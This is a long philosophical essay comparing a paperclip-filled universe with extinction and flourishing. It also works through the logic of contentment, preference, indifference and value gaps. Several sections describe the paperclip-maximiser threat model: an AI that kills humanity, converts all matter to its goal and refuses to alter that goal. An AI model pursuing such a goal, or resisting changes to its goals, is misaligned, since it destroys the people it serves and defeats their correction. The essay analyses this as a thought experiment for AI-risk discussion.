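# Whether a universe of paperclips is worse than extinction, and how being content with an outcome differs from being indifferent to it

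## The three futures being compared

A paperclip maximiser is an imagined AI whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. Since 2003 it has been the standard example of a powerful machine that destroys humanity without malice. Almost everyone agrees that this would be terrible for the people alive at the time. People disagree about whether the universe full of paperclips that came afterwards would be better than, worse than or no different from one in which humanity simply died out, and about how far either falls short of a future in which a civilisation carried on and did well.

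The question came up in 2018 in the comments under "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?", a LessWrong forum post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano called an AI aligned if it tries to do what its operators want. He asked which unaligned AIs, if any, we should be happy to see spread through the universe and get what they want. He called an AI a "good successor" if he would rather hand it the world than gamble on a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. He also described people who feel happy for our AI descendants whatever those descendants choose to do. He wrote that these people agree a paperclip maximiser would be a problem but don't believe a real AI would want anything so uninteresting.

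A commenter shared the happy feeling but rejected the rest of the description. The commenter wrote that paperclip maximisers were not unrealistic, but "they are not really that bad", because humanity would at least have left a permanent mark on the universe. Christiano replied that he had met this view a few times among futurists but thought it rare, whereas thinking the paperclips unlikely was fairly common. In his experience, most people prefer a universe full of diverse conscious beings having fun to one mostly full of identical paperclips. The commenter answered "Yes, I think that too", and said that Christiano was confusing being happy with either of two outcomes with having no preference between them. Christiano allowed that he might have misunderstood, and added, "I would also agree that paperclipping is better than extinction."

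Despite the charge of confusion, Christiano and the commenter ranked the three futures in the same order, with the flourishing civilisation first, paperclips second and extinction last. Christiano gave no reason for ranking paperclips above extinction. The commenter gave two. The first was the permanent mark, and the second, added later in the thread, was that the maximiser itself does not die but "flourishes". The commenter valued that probably less than the flourishing of distant human descendants, "but not by much". Ranking paperclips above extinction is less obvious than putting the flourishing civilisation first, and whether it holds depends a good deal on what "paperclips" and "extinction" mean.

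### Why the machine would use up everything

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, defines the machine by how it chooses. Once it has evaluated two actions, it always prefers the one it expects to lead to more paperclips. In the more detailed version its utility (the quantity it tries to make as large as possible) grows in proportion to the number of paperclips and to how long each one lasts. If paperclip $i$ exists for $t_i$ seconds, then up to a constant

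$$U = \sum_i t_i .$$

The trillionth paperclip adds as much to this sum as the first, so the machine never has enough, and any iron it leaves unused means fewer paperclips.

The same reasoning applies to people. Yudkowsky argued that the maximiser doesn't hate you, but you consist of atoms it could use, so leaving you alive means giving up other uses for those atoms. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) reprinted this claim in a list of Yudkowsky's claims that he set out to answer, and agreed that AIs are not automatically nice. The 2018 commenter doubted that the maximiser would have much reason to use people at first, since there is more accessible iron in space than in human bodies. Others replied that people who had built one superintelligence might build a second, which would compete with the first. The commenter conceded that in the long run, once the easy sources were exhausted, the machine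 would use people too.

A machine clever enough to do all this might still keep its goal, though a common reaction is that it would notice the goal is pointless. Keith Henson suggested something similar on the SL4 mailing list, in a passage Yudkowsky (2004) quoted in his reply. Henson wrote that a machine that started thinking about what paperclips are for might switch to plastic, branch out into report covers, and end up making magnetic media instead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) gives the usual answer, which is that an agent judges its options, including rewriting its goal, by the goal it has now. A machine that wants paperclips will predict that a version of itself with other interests would make fewer of them, so it has a reason not to become that version. The purpose of paperclips doesn't affect this decision. Bostrom restricted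 the argument to agents with a definite, clearly identified top goal, and remarked that humans might not have one.

That paper is also the best-known source of the example. In it, well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing a goal system, and the resulting superintelligence turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom presented the paper at a conference in Baden-Baden in the summer of 2003. Yudkowsky had mentioned paperclips on the Extropians mailing list a few months earlier, on 11 March 2003, which is the earliest confirmed public use. But Bostrom must have written his paper some time before he presented it, so the dates don't settle who had the idea first. Editors of the LessWrong wiki have at different times credited Bostrom, conversations between the two men, and Yudkowsky's mailing-list post.

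The two also drew different lessons from it. In Bostrom's story, people give the machine the wrong goal. Yudkowsky has since said he meant a case in which people aim at one goal and the AI's internal processes settle on another that looks arbitrary from outside. That is why the current LessWrong wiki entry, *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, describes tiny molecular squiggles instead of paperclips. The difference matters for preventing the accident but not for ranking the outcomes, because the universe ends up full of worthless-looking objects either way.

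### The futures themselves

The comparison needs three futures, plus a stricter version of one of them.

| Future | Humanity | The reachable universe | Room for other minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | Survives or has worthy successors | A large and varied civilisation of conscious beings lives well there | A great deal |
| Paperclip universe | Gone | An AI has turned nearly all the matter into identical paperclips | Almost none, apart from any mind the AI itself has |
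| Extinction | Gone | No AI or other successor of ours takes it over | Left open |
| Empty universe | Gone | As in extinction | None, ever |

"Reachable" means the part of the universe that a civilisation or machine starting from Earth could ever get to.

The last two rows are easy to confuse. Human extinction wouldn't guarantee a universe without minds, though people often picture it that way. Another intelligent species might evolve on Earth, or might already exist somewhere else. The empty universe adds the assumption that no mind of any kind exists elsewhere or ever arises again. That assumption is strong and quite possibly false, but it gives a clear zero point for comparing the futures.

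Humanity dies in both the paperclip universe and extinction, so the deaths alone don't distinguish the two futures. If one death were slower or more painful, that would be a reason to prefer the other future, but the reason would have nothing to do with paperclips. The 2018 commenter similarly called the killing very bad but said this way of dying was no worse than others. Christiano had set aside what happens on Earth and asked whether we would appreciate what our successors do with all the other stars and galaxies.

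The word "identical" in the definition of the paperclip universe also matters. In *Let's make paperclips!*, Venkat Arun, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, suspects that a world devoted to paperclips would be surprisingly rich. Arun points out that it would need mining, interplanetary missions and science on a vast scale, and perhaps play and art to keep its machines inventive. If the machines ran different software, evolution might set in. Those that put a little more of their resources into copying themselves and a little less into paperclips would spread, until paperclip-making survived only as a leftover habit.

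This is speculation, but it's a fair warning against assuming that a barren goal must produce a barren world. A civilisation that drifts away from paperclips as Arun describes is no longer a paperclip universe in the sense used here, and if its members are conscious and live well, it is closer to flourishing. The harder case is the one without drift, where a long period of construction comes before the finished heap. The length of that period would depend on the exact goal. The 2018 commenter imagined a machine whose only goal was the number of paperclips at the end of the universe, and thought it would leave the iron where it was and spend the time until then keeping matter out of black holes. Under Yudkowsky's formula, every second of delay lowers the total, so the machine has some reason to start early.

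### Two senses of "bad"

Someone who calls the paperclip universe bad may mean that it is worse than an empty universe, or that it is much worse than the flourishing universe that could have existed instead. The second claim can be true when the first is false, and it is very common to think that this is the case for paperclips.

Some made-up numbers show how the claims differ. Suppose the empty universe has a value of 0 and flourishing has a value of 100. Suppose also that paperclips are worth nothing, so the paperclip universe gets 0, and that extinction gets 5 because someone else might come along. The paperclip universe is then no worse than nothing, but it is a loss of 100 compared with what could have been. It is also slightly worse than extinction, which is a third fact that neither sense of "bad" captures.

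Most warnings about AI that mention paperclips rely on how far the outcome would fall short of what could have been. An older version of the LessWrong wiki entry described what any future general AI would need in order not "to destroy us". An editor later limited the claim to an AI with full power over the reachable universe, and changed the harm to destroying "most potential from a human perspective". Bostrom's paper gives an even clearer case, in which a superintelligence builds a false utopia. We might now judge it desirable, but things essential to human flourishing have been permanently lost. Such a world could be much better than nothing and still be a disaster compared with what could have been.

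In 2018, Christiano could consistently hold that a universe of paperclips is better than extinction and that handing the universe to a paperclip maximiser would be a grave mistake, because the first claim compares paperclips with extinction and the second compares them with flourishing. The commenter's "not really that bad" was a stronger claim, since it was also meant to play down how much worse paperclips are than flourishing.

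### How bad is not how likely

The commenter complained that critics lump together people who underestimate the chance of a paperclip universe and people who think such a universe would be acceptable, if not ideal. Evidence about how AI systems turn out is relevant only to the first group's view.

Evidence gathered since 2018 has led some writers to doubt that an AI trained on human text would come to have a goal as alien as making paperclips. The machine in the original stories had no particular connection to human culture. Today's leading systems start by learning to predict enormous amounts of human writing, and in doing so they pick up a working knowledge of what people value. Separately trained models also tend to develop similar internal representations of the world, so similar in some cases that researchers can translate between them without matched examples. That makes it harder to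 think of each new AI as a random draw from a vast space of possible minds. Bostrom's argument that the goal would stay fixed also requires a single explicit top goal, which a system trained this way may not have.

These are decent reasons to consider literal paperclips, or anything equally arbitrary, less likely. They don't rule it out, because a system could understand very well what people value and still pursue something else.

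People who doubt the paperclip scenario may still expect AI to go badly. In *The Problem* (2024), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, write that they expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Franzen reported this estimate in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026) but disagreed with the alarm, and was more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill other people.

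A figure like Hubinger's covers human extinction by any route, so it doesn't show which of the futures in the table would follow. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) lists an unstoppable disease, a nuclear war and the conversion of the Earth into paperclip factories as ways for AI to wipe out humanity. If the disease or the war killed everyone and no AI continued afterwards, the result would be extinction. The factories lead to the paperclip universe. The two futures may be about equally bad for the victims, and they look different only over the next several billion years.

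### What decides the order

If paperclips have no value of their own, the AI has no inner life, and no other minds would ever have arisen, then the paperclip universe is no better or worse than extinction, because nobody exists in either and nothing in either matters. Anyone who ranks one above the other has to reject at least one of these three assumptions.

If a paperclip, or a lasting trace of humanity, has value even though no one will ever see it, then the paperclip universe contains something of value that the empty universe lacks. The commenter appeals to this kind of value when they cite the permanent mark humanity would leave.

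The AI's own mind may also matter to the comparison. In the 2003 discussion where he brought up paperclips, Yudkowsky gave the example of a theoretical AI design that he described as nonsentient. Many people still picture the maximiser that way, though the definition doesn't require it. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* describes a civilisation of paperclip maximisers who get conscious satisfaction from making more paperclips, and finds nothing contradictory in the idea. An AI like that might be a moral patient, meaning a being whose welfare matters for its own sake. This could count against the paperclip universe as easily as for it. One participant in the 2018 thread thought the paperclip universe might be much worse than extinction by nuclear war, partly because the machine's subsystems might suffer.

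How much a maximiser that fills the galaxies takes from others depends on what else would have happened in that space. It takes nothing from anybody if the universe would otherwise have been empty, but it may take a great deal if the alternative was only human extinction. Another participant in the thread argued that if valuable alien life could probably arise in the region an AI from Earth would reach, then an expanding AI with no moral value is much worse than "blowing ourselves up with nukes". That assumption reverses the ranking that Christiano and the first commenter had agreed on, even if neither of them changes their mind about what a paperclip is worth.

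## Being content with an outcome, preferring another, and being indifferent

The commenter accused Christiano of mixing up "I'd be happy with either X or Y" and "I have no preference between X and Y". Someone who says the first is judging X and Y each on its own merits, while someone who says the second is comparing them. The two often go together in everyday talk, so they are easy to confuse.

### Ranking two outcomes

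Logicians usually start from a single relation called weak preference. If a person thinks outcome X is at least as good as outcome Y, we can write $X \succeq Y$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) derives two further relations from it:

$$X \succ Y \quad\text{if and only if}\quad X \succeq Y \text{ and not } Y \succeq X$$

$$X \sim Y \quad\text{if and only if}\quad X \succeq Y \text{ and } Y \succeq X$$

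Strict preference means ranking X above Y, and indifference means ranking them exactly level. Someone who strictly prefers X to Y cannot consistently prefer Y to X or be indifferent between them. In 2018, Christiano ranked flourishing above paperclips and paperclips above extinction.

Theorists commonly add that these relations carry over from pair to pair, so that anyone with Christiano's ranking must also prefer flourishing to extinction. It is less obvious that indifference carries over. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of 1,000 cups of coffee, where the first has no sugar and each of the others has one grain more than the cup before. A drinker can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups and might call each pair equally good, yet clearly prefers the first cup to the last. A similar series could run from a flourishing universe to a paperclip universe, with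 the AI converting one asteroid at a time. Someone can therefore fail to notice a difference between two outcomes without ranking them as equally good.

"Level" has two senses, which the logician Sören Halldén distinguished in 1957. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) explains that two outcomes are equally good in Halldén's negative sense when neither is better than the other. They are equally good in his positive sense when anything better than one is also better than the other, and anything worse than one is also worse than the other.

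A small improvement to one outcome can test whether someone is indifferent in the positive sense. Suppose someone says they are indifferent between the paperclip universe and extinction, and we add to the paperclip universe a single songbird, living a pleasant life that this person thinks is worth something. The bird makes that universe better, so if it was exactly as good as extinction before, it must now be better than extinction. If the person still can't choose, they have a preference gap and were not indifferent in the positive sense. From here on, "indifference" means the positive sense.

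### Contentment as a threshold

Contentment is an attitude to one outcome. In the simplest model, a person gives each outcome X a value $v(X)$ and has a threshold $t$ for what is good enough. They are content with X when

$$v(X) \ge t .$$

Someone with roughly the 2018 commenter's views might give extinction 0, the paperclip universe 60 and flourishing 100, with a threshold of 50 for being content. (The numbers are invented, and a person who thinks paperclips are worthless would choose very different ones.) This person can consistently be content with both paperclips and flourishing, but not with extinction, and still prefer flourishing to paperclips by 40 points.

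If someone is content with both X and Y, then both values are at least 50, but either could be higher or they could be equal. If someone is content with X but not with Y, then $v(X) \ge t > v(Y)$, so they strictly prefer X. The table gives an example of each possible combination, with the threshold at 50.

| Content with | Strict preference | Indifference |
|---|---|---|
| Both outcomes | Flourishing (100) over paperclips (60) | Two flourishing civilisations that differ only in which galaxy they settle first (100 each) |
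| Exactly one | Paperclips (60) over extinction (0) | Impossible |
| Neither | Extinction (0) over a universe of endless misery (−80) | Extinction by an asteroid that lands in the Pacific, or by one that lands in the Atlantic and kills everyone just as quickly (0 each) |

People most often overlook the bottom row. Someone who has to choose between the two asteroids may not care which one comes, yet find both dreadful. Someone who would rather have extinction than endless misery hasn't said anything in favour of extinction. In *Detaching Betterness From Value*, Rønnow-Rasmussen (2023) argues for an even stronger separation between comparing and approving, in which one thing can be better than another without either being good or bad.

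The threshold can also change while the values stay the same. If the person in the example raises it from 50 to 80, they stop being content with paperclips, but they still rank paperclips below flourishing and above extinction. This is close to Christiano's position. Two people could agree about the value of all three futures and still disagree about whether paperclips are acceptable, because one has a higher threshold.

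A maximiser, by contrast, has no threshold above which it is content. Under Yudkowsky's formula, it prefers whichever of two outcomes has more paperclips and is indifferent between them if the totals are equal. So it can have preferences and be indifferent without ever being content, which is another sign that the three are separate.

It's still easy to see why people confuse being content with being indifferent. A guest who is offered tea or coffee and answers "I'd be happy with either" is usually telling the host to choose. The host reasonably assumes the guest has no preference, because the guest didn't mention one. But the guest can add "though I'd slightly rather have tea" without contradicting themselves, since being happy with either doesn't rule out a preference.

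In 1982 the logician Johan van Benthem proposed a definition of preference that comes close to the host's assumption. A person prefers X to Y when X counts as good among the two and Y doesn't, and has no preference if both count as good. This can work because "good among the two" is already a comparison. Someone choosing between flourishing and paperclips might well say that only flourishing is good among the two. The threshold of 50, by contrast, stays the same whatever the alternative is. We can therefore learn more about a person's ranking from "I'd be happy with either" if their standard shifts with the alternatives than if it is fixed.

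### Being indifferent to an outcome

"Indifferent" is also commonly used with "to". A person who is indifferent *to* something doesn't care whether it happens. The person choosing between the asteroids is indifferent between two extinctions, but not indifferent to extinction, because they would much rather have neither. The 2018 thread has an example of indifference to something. When a participant raised the possibility of the paperclip maximiser suffering, the reply was "Why would I care whether it suffers?"

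Roderick Chisholm and Ernest Sosa defined this use in "On the Logic of 'Intrinsically Better'" (1966). Zimmerman (1983), in *Evaluatively Incomplete States of Affairs*, sets out their scheme. It applies to states of affairs, such as someone's being happy, and its only basic term is "intrinsically better", where "intrinsically" means that a state's consequences don't count. A state is indifferent if it has the same value as its negation, neutral if it has the same value as some indifferent state, good if it is better than some indifferent state, and bad if some indifferent state is better than it. The scheme requires all indifferent states to be equal in value. Otherwise a state could be better than one indifferent state and worse than another, which would make it both good and bad.

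A state of affairs can be neutral without being indifferent. For someone who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter, the existence of pebbles on Mars is indifferent, because it would be no better or worse if there were none. A state in which nobody ever enjoys anything contains nothing good and, as long as nobody is in pain, nothing bad. It therefore seems no better or worse than there being pebbles on Mars, which makes it neutral. But it isn't indifferent, because its negation is that somebody enjoys something, which is good, so it makes sense for this person to care a great deal whether it comes about.

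The empty universe from the previous section fits this description. A person can give it a value of exactly zero and still care very much about avoiding it, because the alternative might have been a flourishing one.

Not every logic of value leaves room for this. Some include a principle called contraposition, which for indifference runs: if X and Y are level, then so are not-Y and not-X. Suppose $n$ is an indifferent state and $p$ is neutral because it is level with $n$. Contraposition then makes not-$n$ level with not-$p$, which gives

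$$p \sim n \sim \neg n \sim \neg p .$$

So $p$ is neither better nor worse than its negation, and every neutral state is indifferent after all. Nicholas Rescher's numerical version goes further. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, a state's negation always has the same value as the state with the sign reversed, so if it is worth 100 that somebody flourishes, it is worth −100 that nobody does. Missing out on something good would then count as an evil, and the paperclip universe would be bad simply for lacking a flourishing civilisation. Chisholm and Sosa's distinction fits better with the common view that missing out on something good and suffering something bad are different kinds of misfortune.

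Zimmerman found a different fault in Chisholm and Sosa's scheme. They counted two states as having the same value whenever neither is better, which is Halldén's negative sense. If at least one indifferent state exists, it follows that every state is good, bad or neutral. But Zimmerman thought that some states of affairs are too incomplete to have any intrinsic value. One example is Smith's being pleased, because Smith might be pleased at Jones's pain, and many philosophers consider such pleasure bad.

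Zimmerman also gave an example in which the value of a pleasure is its intensity multiplied by its duration. A pleasure of intensity 10 and duration 5 is worth 50, so it is better than one of intensity 20 and duration 2, which is worth 40. Without the durations, the values can't be calculated, and one pleasure isn't better just because it is more intense. As a repair, Zimmerman proposed that a state has intrinsic value only if it is better or worse than something, and that two states have the same value only if both have value. Gustafsson has since argued that if some values can't be measured against each other, there is a fourth category besides good, bad and neutral.

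"The universe is full of paperclips" is similarly incomplete, because it doesn't specify whether the AI is conscious, whether it enjoys its work, or whether other civilisations would otherwise have used the space. Someone who can't say how good or bad that outcome is may just need those details, so recording them as indifferent would be a mistake.

### Whether contentment is more than a threshold

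On the threshold model, being content with something means judging that it meets a minimum standard. Cheshire Calhoun's "On Being Content with Imperfection" (2017) gives a richer account, in which being content means appreciating what is good in an imperfect condition. A person who grades their life at 60 out of 100 and needs 50 to pass might still resent the missing 40 too much to appreciate what is good in it. This person is content on the threshold model but not on Calhoun's account.

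Calhoun's account also explains some of what the commenter wrote. Besides saying that a universe of paperclips was good enough, they pointed to something they saw as good in that future, the permanent mark humanity would leave, and said they could be happy about it. Someone who believes such a mark has value has something to appreciate, whether or not the belief is correct.

If contentment depends on appreciation, though, being content with exactly one of two outcomes no longer implies preferring it, as it did in the threshold model. A person might appreciate the lasting mark in the paperclip universe but feel only regret about a future in which humanity survives and wastes most of its opportunities. They are content with the first and not with the second, but they might still rank the second higher because people in it have lives worth living. The same could happen if the person sets a separate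 threshold for each future, asking much more of humans than of a machine. The implication therefore holds only if the person judges both outcomes by one standard of value and one fixed threshold.

Harry Frankfurt's "The Faintest Passion" (1992) gives an account of satisfaction that is even further from a pass mark. Frankfurt wanted to explain what makes some desires truly a person's own. His earlier answer appealed to people's desires about their desires, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes, but the same question then arises about the second desire, then about a third, and so on forever. To stop the regress, Frankfurt appealed to satisfaction, which he understood as the absence of any tendency to change one's condition. Peeters (2016) reports in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that, for Frankfurt, a satisfied person needn't believe anything in particular about their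 condition, or even regard it as satisfactory. If satisfaction required a further approving attitude, the person would have to be satisfied with that attitude too, and the regress would start again.

Frankfurt was writing about satisfaction with oneself, so applying his idea to the fate of the universe stretches it. But the attitude is still recognisable. A person might have no interest in preventing a paperclip universe without having judged it good enough, or judged it at all.

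That is also the main objection to it. Peeters argues that satisfaction in Frankfurt's sense could just as well be resignation, boredom or depression, and cites a similar point by the philosopher David Velleman. It seems wrong to call someone content if they are too depressed to want anything to change. *The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction* partly defends Frankfurt, arguing that critics have often missed his aim, which was to describe how people avoid being passive about what they care about. Even so, the fact that someone doesn't want change isn't good evidence that they approve of how things are. The commenter's remark that humanity is "going away sooner or later anyway" could express either contentment or resignation.

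The three accounts disagree about who counts as content, but on each of them a person can be content with two outcomes and still prefer one. The threshold model allows this whenever both values are high enough and one is higher. On the appreciation account, a person can appreciate what is good in each of two futures and find more good in one. Frankfurt's satisfied person may know that they could be better off.

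### Refusing a free improvement

Frankfurt didn't think a content person had to pursue an outcome they would prefer. His satisfied person may accept a change willingly but has no active interest in bringing one about. Even if they learn that their condition could improve with no net loss, they don't care about the improvement.

Michael Slote defended a similar attitude as reasonable. In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon had introduced the word "satisficing" for taking an option that is good enough when finding the best one would be too difficult. Slote went further. He thought a person could reasonably turn down a better option that they already knew about and could have for free. In *Beyond Optimizing* (1989), he described someone at work in the afternoon who has had a good lunch and isn't hungry. They would enjoy a snack, and there is a refrigerator full of free ones next to the desk,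 but they decide that they're fine as they are. Slote saw nothing irrational in this, and thought it could show admirable moderation.

Philip Pettit replied to an earlier version of the argument in 1984. He argued that a person who thinks one option is better has that as a reason to choose it. To choose the other option, they need a reason that favors it, and "it's good enough" isn't one, because the better option is good enough too. A critic can also question how Slote describes the example. Perhaps the worker doesn't want the interruption, or likes being a person who doesn't snack. In that case the snack has a downside, and refusing it is an ordinary choice of the better option.

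How far Slote and Pettit disagree also depends on what a preference is. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to anything in the mind. On that definition nobody could refuse a snack they preferred to have, because refusing it would mean they preferred to go without. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not followed Samuelson, and its entry treats preferences as comparative judgements. If preferences are judgements, the worker can sincerely judge that the afternoon would be better with a snack and still not reach for it, though whether this is sensible remains open.

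Slote extended the idea from prudence to morality, where an act could be right if its results were good enough. In "Against Satisficing Consequentialism" (2006), Ben Bradley objected that such theories let people prevent good things for no reason. If an outcome of 60 is good enough and the outcome would otherwise be 100, the theory could permit someone to lower it to 60.

The paperclip case makes this objection hard to reject. Suppose a person is content with a paperclip universe but could replace it with a flourishing one by pressing a button, without risk or sacrifice. Whereas the worker who skips a snack gives up only their own small pleasure, a person who doesn't press the button gives up everything that billions of others would have enjoyed, and it's hard to call that moderation. So even if Slote is right about snacks, being content with a paperclip universe wouldn't justify choosing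 it over a flourishing one that is equally available. Real choices usually involve risk, and when they do, a person who wants only to reach a threshold can behave quite differently from one who wants as much value as possible.

The commenter said they preferred the flourishing universe, and never claimed they would leave the button alone. Being content with paperclips in this sense means being able to accept them if they come, and someone who is content in this way can still work hard to bring about something better.

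### The Stoics' preferred indifferents

The ancient Stoics seem to be a counterexample to all these distinctions, because they called health and wealth "preferred indifferents". That term looks like a contradiction if indifference rules out strict preference. The Stoics believed that only virtue is good and only vice is bad, and that a wise person can be completely happy whether sick or healthy. They also thought it reasonable to choose health when virtue doesn't forbid it.

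Diogenes Laertius reports that the Stoics used "indifferent" in two senses. The first covers things that make no difference to happiness, such as health. The second covers things that arouse no inclination for or against them, such as having an odd or even number of hairs on one's head. Only the second sense rules out a preference, and the Stoics didn't apply it to health.

Aristo of Chios, himself a Stoic, objected that calling health a preferred indifferent was practically the same as calling it good. His objection is strong if there is only one scale of value, since health either adds something on that scale or doesn't. The orthodox Stoics needed two scales, one for happiness, on which sickness and health rank equally, and another for choosing between things that don't affect happiness. A wise person is then content with either condition but prefers health. The commenter described the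 same combination of contentment and preference, though the commenter's preference for flourishing could rest on a single scale.

### Judging the 2018 charge

The commenter was right about the logic, because Christiano's remark that most people prefer the diverse universe doesn't refute the claim that paperclips are "not really that bad". The commenter also preferred the diverse universe but was content with both futures, which is coherent on all of the accounts above.

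It's much less clear that Christiano was confused. He never wrote that the commenter had no preference, or that people who are content with paperclips must lack one. He made the remark while estimating how common various views are, and he thought the commenter's view was rare, so he may have been reporting what most people think. He then called the disagreement mostly a matter of degree, which suggests he didn't think the ranking settled the argument.

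Even as a report, though, his observation was weak evidence that the commenter's view is rare. If people were asked only to rank the two universes, the commenter would be in the majority, along with people who find the paperclip universe appalling. To find out how many people could accept that universe, a survey would need a question about it alone. The commenter didn't claim to know the number either, and allowed that people who could accept it might be rare.

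Some of the confusion comes from Christiano's original post, which involves both contentment and preference. He asked which AIs we should be happy about, which invites people to judge each one separately. But he defined a good successor by comparing it with a gamble between extinction and aligned AI. Someone could be content with a paperclip universe and still prefer the gamble, so they wouldn't consider the maximiser a good successor by his definition.

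The commenter's phrase "not really that bad" was ambiguous too. A person can accept the paperclip universe because they find value in it or because they expect little from the alternatives, and the commenter gave reasons of both kinds. The permanent mark and the flourishing of the maximiser are reasons to value the paperclip universe more highly. But the commenter also wrote that humanity will disappear eventually, and that our descendants in a million years may have values that seem as ridiculous to us as paperclips. The second argument lowers what we can hope for without adding any value to paperclips, so somebody could accept it, be content with a paperclip universe, and still rank that universe equal to extinction.

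## Having no preference without being indifferent

Someone who says "I have no preference" between two futures may be indifferent, meaning they rank the two exactly equal. They may instead have a preference gap, meaning they have thought about both futures without managing to rank one higher or judge them equal. Or they may not have formed an opinion yet, or may not care about a world they won't live to see.

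Any of these people might agree to flip a coin, so we don't learn much from watching what they choose. We learn more if we make one of the futures slightly better and ask again.

### The small-improvement test

The songbird example in the previous section was an informal version of the Small Improvement Argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2025), Leonard Savage hinted at this test in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. The philosopher Ruth Chang later gave the argument its name.

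For the futures, let $P$ be the paperclip universe, $P^+$ the same universe with one contented songbird in it, and $E$ extinction. Suppose a person answers three questions like this:

1. Do you prefer $P$ to $E$, or $E$ to $P$? Neither.
2. Do you prefer $P^+$ to $P$? Yes.
3. Do you prefer $P^+$ to $E$? No.

These answers rule out a tie. If two things are exactly level, one can replace the other in any comparison, a principle that Chang, in *Hard Choices* (2017), calls the Substitutability of Equality. So if $P$ and $E$ were level, we could put $E$ in place of $P$ in the second answer:

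$$P^+ \succ P \ \text{ and } \ P \sim E \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P^+ \succ E$$

The third answer contradicts this.

The second question is worth asking even if the answer seems obvious, because it identifies people who don't care about unseen worlds. They won't prefer the universe with the bird to the one without it. For them the bird isn't an improvement, and the test requires one.

| State of mind | Prefers $P^+$ to $P$? | Prefers $P^+$ to $E$? |
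|---|---|---|
| Tie | Yes | Yes |
| Preference gap | Yes | No |
| No opinion yet | Probably | Doesn't know |
| Doesn't care about unseen worlds | No | No |

The improvement has to be just big enough for the person to notice. If we added a million happy planets instead of a songbird, most people with a gap would choose the paperclip universe too. Preferring $P^+$ to $E$ doesn't prove that there was a tie before, because the person may have had a gap so narrow that one songbird was enough to create a preference.

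A gap is also easy to confuse with an unformed opinion. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, describes a hiring committee that has read everything two philosophers have written, argued about it at length, and concluded that neither is more talented. The committee has evidence that neither is better, whereas someone who has only glanced at the files lacks evidence that one is. Few people have studied the paperclip universe as carefully as the committee studied its candidates, so many of the gaps they report may be unformed opinions.

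### Three answers from 2013

We can try this on real answers from a 2013 LessWrong thread, *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?*, in which a user called DataPacRat offered a choice between two disasters. In one, all life in the solar system, and presumably the universe, dies except for an intelligent paperclip-making AI. In the other, the AI dies as well.

One person said they would flip a coin, because they wouldn't be around to experience either future and so "present-me doesn't care either way". When someone replied sarcastically that this must be why they wouldn't give their life to save the world, the first person answered that in that case plenty of other people would survive. So they do care about some worlds they will never see, as long as there are people in them. They would most likely flip a coin because they consider the two futures equally empty, and one surviving human would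 probably break the tie. They don't explain why the AI, which survives in one of the futures and certainly wants something, doesn't count.

Another participant wrote that the two scenarios had "equal utility to me, as close as I can tell". They cared about beings with feelings and assumed that the AI had none. This is probably a tie too, or a preference too small for them to detect, since they judged both futures by a single standard and found almost nothing of value in either. They added that, insofar as the AI was a person, they would half-heartedly wish it ill, so if they have a hidden preference, it is probably for the future without the AI. A songbird has feelings, so it should be enough to decide which future they prefer.

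A third answer was to choose the AI, but by a margin so small that even a slight chance of some third outcome could change the decision. That is a strict preference, though a very weak one. Say that the future in which everything dies is worth 0, the AI's survival is worth 0.001, and a flourishing civilisation is worth 100. If letting everything die brought with it a probability $p$ of flourishing, it would become the better choice as soon as

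$$100p > 0.001,$$

which is to say when $p$ is above one in 100,000. If the person had been exactly indifferent, any probability above zero would have been enough. If they had a gap, one in 100,000 might have made no difference.

Money can also reveal a weak preference. Elsewhere in the thread, someone imagined two lifeless planets, one with copies of all the Earth's museums and libraries buried where nobody will ever find them. A participant said they would pick the planet with the libraries, other things being equal, but wouldn't pay five dollars for it. They had a preference, then, but it was worth less than five dollars to them. Someone with a gap would probably still have had no preference if five dollars were added to either side.

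None of these three people seems to have a preference gap, and DataPacRat's follow-up questions didn't really allow for one. DataPacRat asked people to compare the AI with a single bacterium, then a population of trilobites, then a population of australopithecines, until they found the point of equal value. Someone with a gap would find a stretch of the series where they preferred neither, instead of a single point, and making the organisms slightly more impressive wouldn't give them a preference.

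A gap is most likely when a person cares about at least two things that favor different outcomes. Some participants liked the idea of paperclips as a memorial to humanity, while others thought it a pity to turn the beautiful parts of a lifeless universe into paperclips. Someone who held both views could easily be unable to rank the two futures, and making the memorial last slightly longer might not change that.

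### Where gaps come from

The philosopher Joseph Raz thought that some options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of a person who could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and slightly improving the legal one doesn't make it seem better than the musical one, so Raz concluded that the two are incomparable. On this view, someone who has no preference between paperclips and extinction, but isn't indifferent, may be seeing the situation correctly, because there is no ranking to find.

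Chang agrees that neither career has to be better and that they don't have to be equal, but denies that this makes them incomparable. In her best-known example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative, and they are too different to be equally creative. She then imagines a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly worse than the last in a single respect, and ends with a terrible one called Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so they are comparable. Chang thinks that so small a difference between neighbours can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so we can work back up the line and conclude that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too. Since neither is better and they aren't equal, they must stand in a fourth relation, which Chang calls being "on a par".

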